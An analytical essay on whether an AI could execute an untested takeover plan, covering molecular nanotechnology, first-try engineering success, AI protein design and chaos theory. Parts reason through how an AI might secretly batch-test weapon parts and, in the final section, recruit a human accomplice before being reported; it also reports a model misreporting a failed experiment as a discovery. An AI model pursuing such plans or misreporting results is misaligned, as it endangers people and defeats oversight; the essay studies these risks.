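*Mechanosynthesis*, an overview in the cryonics newsletter Biostasis, argues that the experiments settle the central point of the old debate in Drexler's favour, and that the remaining work is engineering. Cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them, have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it seems fair within its limits. The overview also says that nobody has built a molecular assembler.

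Much engineering remains. The four transfers that make two neighbouring chains have about a 70% chance of all succeeding. Building a 3,500-atom gear two atoms at a time would take 1,750 transfers. Each transfer would have to succeed 99.96% of the time to give an even chance of finishing without a mistake. At a 93% success rate per transfer, a perfect run would practically never happen. A machine that could find and undo each mistake wouldn't need a perfect run, and the microscope lets researchers inspect every step. But they currently do this one transfer at a time, with tools that each work only once.

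### Many routes, and the need for one

People who find the takeover stories plausible have several answers to this history. One is that the failures of a small group of humans don't limit a superintelligence. The Nanofactory Collaboration was very small. It valued its members' contributions of time and equipment at about $200,000 a year until 2007 and about $800,000 a year for the next three years. Its slow progress is therefore weak evidence about what a large, well-funded effort could do, whether humans or AIs ran it. The move to silicon is better evidence because a competent team solved the problem that had stopped Moriarty, though they did so by experiment.

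The other main answer is that an inventor needs only one route to work. Diamond is one of a vast number of materials, and mechanosynthesis is one of several ways to build. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people designed many useless flying machines before anyone flew, and those failures didn't make aeroplanes impossible. They think sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than enthusiasts hope, but usually wrong that it will never come.

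This is a good reason to expect that someone will eventually build some kind of molecular factory, but a weaker reason to expect an AI to build one without failures. The inventors of the aeroplane learned which designs were useless by watching them crash. To skip that stage, an AI would have to recognise which route works before trying it. Having many routes helps if the AI can test several of them in private, or if it can calculate which ones are very likely to work, as Blue and colleagues could with their second tool.

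Readers of titotal's investigation disagreed about how much it should reassure people. One compared the situation to a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says that the ship will hit a sandbar. The reader argued that the passenger could still be right, but that the others should believe the warning a little less. Another reader replied that the real warning was about a saboteur, and that the boilers had only been an example of what a saboteur might do.

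Both readers have a point, because how much the example's failure matters depends on why it fails. If ten independent routes to a decisive weapon each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%, and ruling one out lowers it only to 37%. But if diamond machines fail as a one-shot plan because nobody can design new chemistry without years of laboratory work, the same reason counts against every other route that needs new chemistry. It counts much less against routes that rely on things people already know how to make.

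### Forecasts

Enthusiasts have been badly wrong about when molecular nanotechnology would arrive. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated 2015. In 1999 Yudkowsky suspected that progress had sped up since then, and guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration thought complex medical robots made of diamond might be possible by the 2020s. In 2006 Mihail Roco, a senior adviser on nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, expected some of the field's biggest benefits, such as medical nanorobots, to take 10 to 30 years. His range runs to 2036, so he could still be right.

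Sceptics expected a much longer wait. In 2023, titotal guessed that at the current pace the technology would take at least 60 years, if it ever came. Moriarty told titotal that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. He pointed out that in the 33 years since researchers first arranged single atoms, nobody had used a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure, and that picking up an atom and putting it down reliably was much harder than pushing it around.

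Three years later, researchers can reliably place a pair of carbon atoms, at least on silicon. titotal's 2023 estimate of 60 years, which runs to 2083, now looks somewhat too long, since titotal assumed that hardly anyone was working on the problem. But the estimate isn't absurd, because the remaining steps are probably harder than those already done.

Neither set of dates is an estimate of how fast a superintelligence would work. titotal deliberately left out an intelligence explosion and considered only the next decade or so. Yudkowsky and Soares think that inventing such machines mostly takes thinking and that the testing needn't take very long, but they don't estimate how long. In the discussion of titotal's work, someone who runs a nanotechnology company and has seen precise simulations fail in the laboratory said the job would take years of experiments, no matter who did the thinking.

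The one programme with a known history gives a rough idea of the time needed. Freitas and Merkle's group began experiments in late 2008 and published the placement of carbon atoms in May 2026, more than 17 years later. An AI that worked ten times as fast would have needed nearly two years to get that far, and it would still not have had a factory. It might go faster than that, because it could avoid diamond and the other dead ends. But most of the remaining steps need physical work in a vacuum chamber at very low temperatures, which would be hard to speed up without a great deal of equipment.

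titotal thought that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that attempted this. The history of the research gives some reason for doubt. CBN Nano Technologies employed dozens of scientists, took money from the Canadian government and held public patents, including Freitas, Merkle and colleagues' *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*. A physicist who went looking for this research in 2023 still concluded that it had all but stopped.

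## How often new designs work the first time

The Nanofactory Collaboration is a single case, and its members chose an unusually hard task with very little money. A broader guide to an untested invention's chances is how often new designs by people and AIs have worked in their first full trial. Success rates have ranged from almost never to nearly always. They have been highest when the makers had already tested most of the parts, or when the new design differed little from old ones.

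### The two bombs of 1945

The United States built two kinds of atomic bomb during the Second World War, and both worked the first time. It set off a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three weeks later it dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, although nobody had ever exploded one.

The physicists skipped a test of the uranium bomb because they were sure of the design. The bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, making a lump large enough for a chain reaction. Engineers understood guns, and the scientists at Los Alamos had studied the chain reaction in small experiments that stopped short of an explosion. They also skipped the test because the factories had produced only enough suitable uranium for one bomb.

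A gun design would not work for plutonium, because plutonium from reactors gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would have started too early and blown the pieces apart. The plutonium bomb instead used explosives to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from every side at once, which nobody had done before. The scientists ran a betting pool on the size of the Trinity explosion, and their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons.

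Two days before the Trinity test, Manhattan Project scientists rehearsed by setting off a copy of the bomb without plutonium. Their measurements wrongly suggested that the real bomb would fail. After a night of calculation, the physicist Hans Bethe found that a perfect bomb would have given the same readings.

By 1954, American designers had exploded more than forty bombs and had good reason to trust their understanding. That March, in a test called Castle Bravo, they exploded a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million. The fuel contained lithium-7, which they had assumed would hardly react, but it did react and made the explosion much larger. The designers had been confident in 1945 and were confident again in 1954, so confidence alone is weak evidence that a test is unnecessary.

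### Rockets, chips and space probes

New companies' first attempts to reach orbit have usually failed. Nine American and European companies made their first attempt between 2006 and 2025, and eight failed. The exception, Blue Origin, had spent a decade flying a smaller rocket that doesn't reach orbit. SpaceX failed three times before reaching orbit in 2008. By 2010 it had enough experience that its next design, the much larger Falcon 9, reached orbit on its first flight.

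Experienced builders can also fail on the first try. Europe's Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight in 1996, although its builders had been launching rockets since the 1970s. They had reused guidance software that worked well on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster. As a result, a number grew too large for the space the software allotted to it, and the guidance system shut down.

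Computer chips should be a much easier case. The physics is well understood, the parts are standard, and engineers can simulate a chip in great detail before manufacturing it. Yet in a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects had a first manufactured version that was ready for production, down from 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020. The share fell as chips became more complicated.

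This figure makes chips look less reliable than they are. When a chip needs a second version, the first usually switches on and does most of its work, and companies often accept the risk of needing another version so they can start selling sooner. A team that could never make another chip would spend longer checking. Still, the survey is some evidence against the idea that good simulation makes trials unnecessary, because few products are easier to simulate than chips.

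Spacecraft show what people can do when they have only one chance. NASA has tried to land on Mars ten times and succeeded nine times. In 2012 it lowered the one-tonne Curiosity rover on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Engineers could not fully rehearse this landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker, but they tested the parachute in a wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on aircraft. The first complete landing worked. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had 344 points at which a single failure could have ruined the mission, and none of them failed.

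These successes are the best evidence that a new and complicated design can work the first time, but they were expensive. Webb took more than twenty years and about $10 billion. Thousands of people built and tested it openly, and they could stop to fix whatever broke before launch. An AI might need less time, but this much testing would be hard to hide.

Careful makers also miss flaws. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because technicians had misassembled the device that checked the mirror's shape during polishing. A simpler device had shown the error, but the makers dismissed its reading because they thought the other device was more accurate. Astronauts installed corrective optics in 1993. An attacker would not have three years to repair a similar flaw in a weapon.

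### One try with a ball and a cup

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, turned this problem into a workshop exercise, described in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023). He rolls a metal ball down a toy-car track and off the edge of a table. Participants must say where to put a cup on the floor to catch it, and they get one try. Beforehand they can measure anything they like and run parts of the course, though the rules discourage trials that cover more than about half of it.

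Most people treat it as a school physics problem. If a ball starts at height *h* above the end of the track and slides without friction, it leaves the track at speed

*v* = √(2*gh*),

where *g* is the strength of gravity. If it leaves horizontally and falls a height *H* to the floor, it lands at a distance

*d* = *v* × √(2*H*/*g*).

When a solid ball rolls without slipping, two sevenths of its energy goes into spin, so its speed is √(10*gh*/7), about 15% less than it would be without spin. A participant the essay calls Alison first calculated a speed of 3.4 metres per second and a distance of 0.8 metres. Correcting for spin would reduce the distance to about 0.68 metres. Alison made a correction of this kind and still missed the cup completely.

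The equations assume a rigid track, and the toy track bends. Alison had noticed this at the start, guessed that it couldn't matter much, and spent her effort on the calculations she knew how to do. (Expert instinct is no protection either. One commenter argued from physical intuition that the spin would be too small to matter.)

A participant called Robert succeeded. He dropped the ball on camera and confirmed that it fell as the textbook predicts, so he could trust the equations for the flight through the air. Then he filmed the ball rolling to the bottom of the track, where someone stopped it, and watched the video about ten times. He saw the track bend and began to work out the effect, but then realised that he could read the ball's final speed directly from the video and ignore everything that had happened on the track.

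Between 5% and 15% of participants succeed, and Wentworth attributes half of those successes to luck. One person, for example, left out a factor of two, and the error happened to give the right answer for that day's track. Of about four attempts that measured the speed from video, roughly half worked. One failure came from a group that had a good measurement and a bad calculation, couldn't agree which to use, and averaged them. The ball lands in the same place every time, so someone who follows the right method carefully hardly needs luck.

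*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* compares the task to writing a program that must work on its first run. The programmer should assume the code has several errors, test each piece separately, and look into anything odd, especially in the parts that seem hardest to understand.

One commenter took the exercise as a metaphor for why an AI probably couldn't build advanced nanotechnology on the first try. Another replied that a superintelligence would be at least as clever as Robert and could choose a method that avoided the messy parts. Both are partly right. Robert won by thinking well about what to measure, but he still had to measure it. If he hadn't been able to film the ball, he would have known only that Alison's answer was doubtful.

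A reviewer of the essay thought the winning method came close to cheating, because Robert ran the ball down the entire track, which the rules seemed to forbid. The reviewer asked whether the exercise was possible without such a run, and Wentworth said it seemed "way harder". An AI that couldn't rehearse its attack would have a similar problem.

### What happens when laboratories build AI designs

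Proteins provide the best evidence of how often AI designs work the first time, because Yudkowsky's scenario starts with them and laboratories now test AI-designed proteins by the hundred. Most of these tests check whether a new protein binds, or sticks, to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do.

OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins for five targets using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs the laboratory made, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, had a 19% success rate when its makers introduced it.

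In an easier task from the same work, the models rewrote parts of antibodies that already bound their targets. Among the redesigns, 128 of 182 small antibody fragments (70%) and 179 of 272 pieces from antibodies used as drugs (66%) still bound. Changes to working designs succeeded about six times as often as new designs, which fits the general pattern in engineering. This also suggests that an AI would have a far better chance with a modified organism than with a factory made of new kinds of parts.

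Other AIs have done better with new designs. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets, and at least one design bound to its target in 14 cases. In all, 354 designs bound, a success rate of about 27%, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical industry project. The rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on how the models worked. Claude ran existing protein-design software and ranked its own candidates before anyone made them. Of the designs it ranked first, 49% bound, so its rankings partly predicted which designs would work.

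Results vary widely between targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's designs, found that 80% bound to the protein TREM2, compared with 38% of human competitors' designs. For another protein, Claude's best design bound about fifty times as tightly as the best previous entry. But for a protein from the Nipah virus, none of its designs beat the best human one. Professional protein designers are therefore a fair comparison for AI, which already outperforms most of them but is still unreliable.

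Binding is also only the first requirement for a useful protein. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's report, notes that tests of the proteins' stability, safety, biological activity and effects on other molecules would come later. A part for a molecular factory would have to bind to its neighbours and then move or carry out a reaction at the right time.

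Software has designed larger things that worked the first time. In 2024 LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, fired a small rocket engine that its program had designed with little human involvement, and the engine worked in its first test. The program applies rules that experienced engineers wrote, and the engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, a combination that rocket builders have used since the 1950s. This is an impressive way to design familiar things quickly, but the test is little evidence of whether unfamiliar designs would work the first time.

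### Robots and office work

An AI that meant to build anything in secret would need to handle physical objects or direct others to. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Each model had first practised every task five times and could keep the notes and code it had written. The scored episodes used the same tasks with new rooms, lighting and details, so a model without this practice would presumably do worse.

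These figures will date quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot systems, tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Even so, a robot that completes a task 80% of the time will fail on one first attempt in five.

A model that describes a situation correctly may also misjudge it when it has to act. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations twice, first as written questions and then while the models controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. In control of the robot, they often failed to understand where they were or what was in front of them, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought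 a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the failure rates don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the results do show that a model's good written answers are weak evidence that it will act well, and a plan that exists only as text has so far been tested only in writing, which is easier.

Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of the models met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts, although they could have made more. This is a bad habit for anyone who has to succeed in a single public trial. NASA's engineers succeed on Mars because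 they reject many earlier versions in private.

The habit may not last. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements in that round, up from 65% for the leaders a month earlier. Epoch AI had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because an AI usually produced an acceptable one in a single try.

### Work that a checker can confirm

AI's record in mathematics looks different. In 2026, AI systems settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, including the Erdős conjecture mentioned earlier. OpenAI's AI also solved a famous open problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. According to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026), physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step,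 before the company released the written proof.

A checker of this kind changes what an AI needs to be good at. Suppose that an AI finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

A proof checker rejects bad proofs, so they do no harm. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but that is far less work than reading a thousand pages of proof. Programmers get a similar benefit from running their code, although automatic tests miss many faults that a program's maintainers would object to.

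Without a checker, the same AI would have to pick one of its 500 proofs and rely entirely on it, with a chance of being right close to 1%. Its best work would be as good as before, but it couldn't tell which of the proofs that was.

AI's successes in mathematics are poor evidence that an untested takeover plan would succeed. A computer can check a proof, but it cannot confirm that a weapon will work, that people will respond as expected or that nothing important is missing from the plan. An AI would have to rely on its own judgement of a kind of plan that no one had ever carried out.

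Partial checks can still help a great deal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars, where nobody could rehearse the drive. NASA's engineers first ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover, built from years of experience driving it. An AI with an equally good simulation of its own weapon might be able to rely on it nearly as safely. But, as with molecular machines, people have such simulations mainly for things they have already built.

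In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb calculated that an explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. They had to rely on this calculation without being able to check it, and it was right. But a commenter in the discussion of johnswentworth and Lorell points out that the first calculations behind the Castle Bravo mistake came from the same people at the same gathering. One of the group's two conclusions was badly wrong, and they did not learn which for twelve years.

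### What a success rate of 11% would mean

The protein results allow a rough calculation of how much testing matters. Suppose that each new design has an 11% chance of working, as with GPT-6.2's proteins, and that successes are independent. If an AI has 20 designs for the same part and can test them all, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%.

If it instead needs five different parts that must all work, and can test none of them, its chance is

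0.11⁵ ≈ 0.000016,

or about 1 in 60,000. The designer is equally skilled in both cases. The AI can test all 20 designs in one batch, so the good odds don't require many rounds of trial and error, but they do require someone to make the parts and report what happened.

The table shows how quickly better design would raise the chance of success. The first four rows use the success rates from the laboratory tests above, and the last two use hypothetical rates.

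| Design | Chance that each works | At least one of 20 works | Five untested parts all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2's new binding proteins | 11% | 90% | 1 in 60,000 |
| Claude's new binding proteins | 27% | 99.8% | 1 in 700 |
| Claude's own first choices | 49% | Almost certain | 1 in 35 |
| OpenAI's redesigned antibody fragments | 70% | Almost certain | 1 in 6 |
| A better designer | 90% | Almost certain | 59% |
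| A much better designer | 99% | Almost certain | 95% |

Better design helps the AI much more when it can't test than when it can, because testing already gives it a good chance of success. For a plan with five untested parts to have even odds of working, each part would need to work about 87% of the time. A superintelligence might well reach that rate for proteins similar to natural ones, since the best AIs already succeed 70% of the time when they modify a working protein. Nobody has comparable figures for more unusual parts.

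An AI could also improve its odds without designing any better. If it made 20 versions of each of the five parts, 100 in all, and tested every one, the chance of finding a working version of all five would be

0.90⁵ ≈ 59%.

If the AI tested 40 versions of each of the five parts, and each version had an 11% chance of working, the chance of finding a working version of every part would be about 95%. One batch of 200 tests would therefore help as much as raising the success rate from 11% to 99%. Commercial laboratories routinely handle orders of that size, as OpenAI's 322 designs show. So an AI could plausibly test the parts of its weapon, even if it couldn't test the whole weapon.

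These estimates assume that designs succeed or fail independently. The results for OpenAI's five targets show that this assumption can be far wrong. Of the 35 successful designs, 18 were for one target, and the other four targets had 8, 5, 3 and 1. If the laboratory tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rates ranged from roughly 28% to under 2%. Twenty designs would then almost certainly include a success for the easiest target, but would have only about a 27% chance of including one for the hardest. Averaged over the five targets, the chance is about 72% instead of 90%.

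A larger set of results shows the same effect. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 designed up to 20 new antibodies for each of 52 targets, and that about 16% of the designs bound to their targets. If the successes had been independent, 20 designs would have included at least one that bound for about 97% of the targets, but only half the targets had one. Some targets were too hard for the model, and more designs of the same sort would probably have failed on them too.

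A real factory would need far more than five parts, so the five-part figure makes the plan look more likely to work in that respect. But the figure also leaves out backups and safety margins, which would improve the plan's chances.

### Knowing what one does not know

Robert succeeded partly because he distrusted the textbook equations before he knew what was wrong with them. An AI with a limited number of secret tests would need the same ability, so that it could use those tests on the assumptions most likely to fail.

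Today's models differ widely in something close to this. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. The company looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. In its tests of October and November 2026 the results were:

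| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A plan might depend on five facts that the AI doesn't know. If the AI guesses in 59% of such cases, and each case is independent, the chance that it recognises all five gaps is 0.41⁵, or about 1%. If it guesses in 4% of them, the chance is about 82%. An AI that rarely guesses would know what to test, or that it wasn't ready. General ability doesn't determine how often a model guesses, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models in the world and guesses more than any other in the table.

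The comparison is rough. The test covers known facts, but the gaps in a plan for a new weapon would include facts that nobody has discovered yet. A model may also guess when answering questions because its training rewarded answers, even if it can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be wrong. Such a model might be much more careful when planning its own attack.

Recognising a gap also includes noticing odd results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported this as an important discovery about what the models could do.

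## Chaos and the limits of prediction

An AI that knew exactly what it didn't know could use its secret tests to fill most of the gaps in its knowledge. Some gaps would remain because in chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow so fast that nobody can predict the system's later state. Some critics of the takeover stories argue that no amount of thinking can make a plan reliable if it depends on such a system.

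### What makes a system chaotic

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chaotic system is deterministic, nonlinear and sensitive to its starting point. Deterministic means that the same start always leads to the same outcome. Nonlinear means that the effect isn't simply proportional to the cause. Sensitivity means that a small difference δ₀ between two starting points grows, on average, like

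δ(*t*) = δ₀ × e^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is greater than zero. The system must also stay within bounds. Two bank accounts that earn compound interest drift apart exponentially too, but anyone can predict both balances, because the error never grows as a share of the total.

A simple rule can be chaotic. One such rule is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.2, the results are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, and then the same four again. Starting from 0.201, they are 0.402, 0.804, 0.608 and 0.216. By the ninth step, the second sequence is at 0.912 and the first is back at 0.4. The gap between them has doubled at every step, from 0.001 to 0.512.

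This rule involves no randomness. A chaotic system restarted from exactly the same state would repeat itself, whereas in a truly random process, such as radioactive decay, two identical atoms can decay at different times. Chaos and randomness are hard to tell apart in practice. Poon, Li and Wu (2010) explain that the usual test for chaos becomes ambiguous when measurement noise or outside disturbances affect the data.

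Chaos is also different from complexity. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) describes the 40,000 neurons that control a human heart. They work so regularly that surgeons can move the heart into another body, where it may go on beating for a decade or more.

Even an observer clever enough to learn the rules of a chaotic system perfectly can't predict it for long. As Exploratorium's *Deterministic Chaos* explains, very accurate measurements eventually become useless, and the only way to find out where the system is now is to measure it again.

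### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is useful until the growing error reaches that size, which happens after a time

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of the starting measurement's accuracy, so each tenfold improvement adds the same amount of time. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds about ten days, and a million times more accurately adds about twenty.

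*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), part of a study of chaos by the research group AI Impacts, uses this to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson reply that any real intelligence would know the present only approximately, and in a chaotic system that isn't enough to predict the distant future even approximately. They say that after about ten days, a detailed weather simulation does worse than a guess based on the local climate.

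Climate statistics are still useful when the weather can't be predicted. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, proposes that chaos makes events in the distant past practically irrelevant to the probability of a later event. Knowing today's weather hardly changes the odds of rain on a given day next year, but the climate may still give a good estimate of those odds. Heninger and Johnson agree that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems. In more complicated systems, the statistics may also change unpredictably.

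### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) worked out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm. The calculation compares two balls on almost the same path:

1. The balls approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart.
2. Because the disk is curved, they hit its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d*/*R*.
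3. Bouncing off doubles this difference, so their new paths diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
4. They travel at least 5 cm to the next disk, and by then they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d* apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it.

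| Error at the start | Bounces until the error is about 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16 |
| A ten-millionth of the width of an atom | 22 |

Heninger says Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems too strict. For an object as heavy as a steel pinball, about 80 grams, the principle alone would allow roughly the precision in the last row of the table. But the ball and disks are made of jiggling atoms, so nobody could use that precision, and it would add only about ten bounces to the prediction anyway. Heninger's conclusion therefore still holds. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but it couldn't predict the thirtieth either.

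### The argument against long plans

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the limits of prediction to a story about an AI confined to a box. The AI says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they talk to. This starts a chain of events, too subtle for any human to follow, that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because at least one step would depend on something that no intelligence could predict.

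That seems right, but AI Impacts found no written version of the story and says that few people's views depend on it. The underlying argument also applies to other plans. If a plan works only when a chaotic system ends up in one particular state, and that state lies beyond the prediction horizon, the planner can't know beforehand that the plan will work. More data and faster computers would reduce the need for laboratory experiments, but they would hardly extend the prediction horizon.

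Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think intelligence helps most with short-term goals, because long-term ones depend on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because people are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

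### Control without prediction

Heninger also claims that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Most of the debate in the comments was about this claim, and the critics had the stronger arguments. Weather is chaotic, but a thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without forecasting it, by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off.

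Heninger's mathematics shows that nobody can predict a pinball's bounces beyond a certain point, but this doesn't limit how many points a player can score. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. According to one critic, they can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired.

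The same formula shows why correction is so effective. Suppose a player could nudge the ball to within a millimetre of the intended path after every bounce. The error would grow to only about five millimetres before the next correction, so the player could keep the ball on course for as many bounces as they liked. To plan 100 bounces in advance without corrections, the player would need to know the starting position to within about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷² metres, which is impossible. But the corrections have to be frequent. If the player could act only after every third bounce, the error would grow from a millimetre to 12.5 cm before each correction.

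AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) states that the controller of a chaotic system must be able to influence the same things that the chaos amplifies, and must do so before the error grows. Engineers do this in experimental fusion reactors, where fast electronics adjust magnetic fields to hold a turbulent plasma in place. A pendulum will balance upside down without any measurement if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

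Designers can also avoid chaotic designs. A catapult arm with a swinging weight can behave like a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos. In *Applications of Chaos*, the trebuchet enthusiast Hastings Greer says that a trebuchet doesn't win competitions if people have to solve the double pendulum to aim it. Chaos theory helps engineers see which designs to reject, and an AI could use it the same way.

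A planner can also reach the goal by another route. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a page on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, lists dozens of ways to convince someone of a high score, including using magnets, hiring a professional, reprogramming the machine and bribing a judge. Most require no skill at predicting a bouncing ball.

Another reply is that the argument from chaos would also rule out things humans have already done. Humans can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they have built aeroplanes and gone to the Moon. A defender could say that people have already found most of the regularities in the world, leaving a superintelligence little to discover except chaos. But nobody has shown this, and it would imply that human science is nearly finished.

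Some critics went further and argued that chaos helps whoever wants control, because a tiny push in the right place can have an enormous effect. This is true only while the controller keeps watching and pushing, since, as one participant pointed out, a chaotic system stops following the plan once the controller loses contact with it. Other people may also be steering the system, and if they can see and correct changes faster than the AI can, they may cancel a small push without knowing who made it.

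AI Impacts accepts much of this. It acknowledges that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables, that engineers can sometimes remove it, and that people can sometimes control it. The two sides disagree mainly about how often a planner would face chaos it could neither avoid nor control.

### Which parts of a takeover plan are chaotic

The inside of a molecular factory is probably among the more predictable parts of such a plan. As AI Impacts notes, engineers can make solid objects run on a track, but they can't fully constrain a fluid. Heat makes the tools in Drexler's designs wobble, but their stiffness pulls them back, so the error doesn't grow over time. Machines that float in water would be harder to predict.

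Once the machines are in the open air, nobody can predict where a particular one will be in a month. This would ruin some plans, such as one that needed a machine to drift to a particular building by a certain day. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on the path of any one machine, because the machines are everywhere before they strike. Turbulence might even help by mixing them through the air. The AI would mostly need to know roughly how long the spread would take, and it could wait longer if it was unsure.

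Chaos is only one reason that groups of people can be hard to predict. Traffic can flow chaotically, although road engineers try to prevent it. AI Impacts thinks financial markets pose a different problem, because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. Governments that suspected an attack would also change their behaviour in response to what they saw. An AI that relied on peacetime statistics could therefore be badly wrong, even if the crisis was not chaotic in the strict sense.

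Most of the evidence about chaos in individual humans comes from neurons. In one experiment, researchers shone a flickering light on the retinas of salamanders and humans. Up to nine flashes per second, the neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, it was chaotic. The same cells can therefore be regular or chaotic, depending on what they are doing. During an epileptic seizure, when the whole brain is clearly chaotic, small differences double in less than about half a second. Researchers still disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or just noisy.

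AI Impacts infers that even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in whatever respects the brain is chaotic. If so, an AI couldn't copy a president's mind and test thousands of sentences on the copy to find one certain to work on the president. One commenter found this mildly reassuring, because if an AI had to keep renewing its influence over a person, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break it.

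But manipulation doesn't require that kind of precision. Con artists can't simulate anyone's brain, and they succeed by approaching many people and continuing with those who respond. Suppose an AI needs one accomplice, and each person it approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing and a 2% chance of reporting it. If it keeps approaching people, it will find an accomplice before anyone reports it about five times out of six (0.10/0.12), even though it can't predict what any one person will do.

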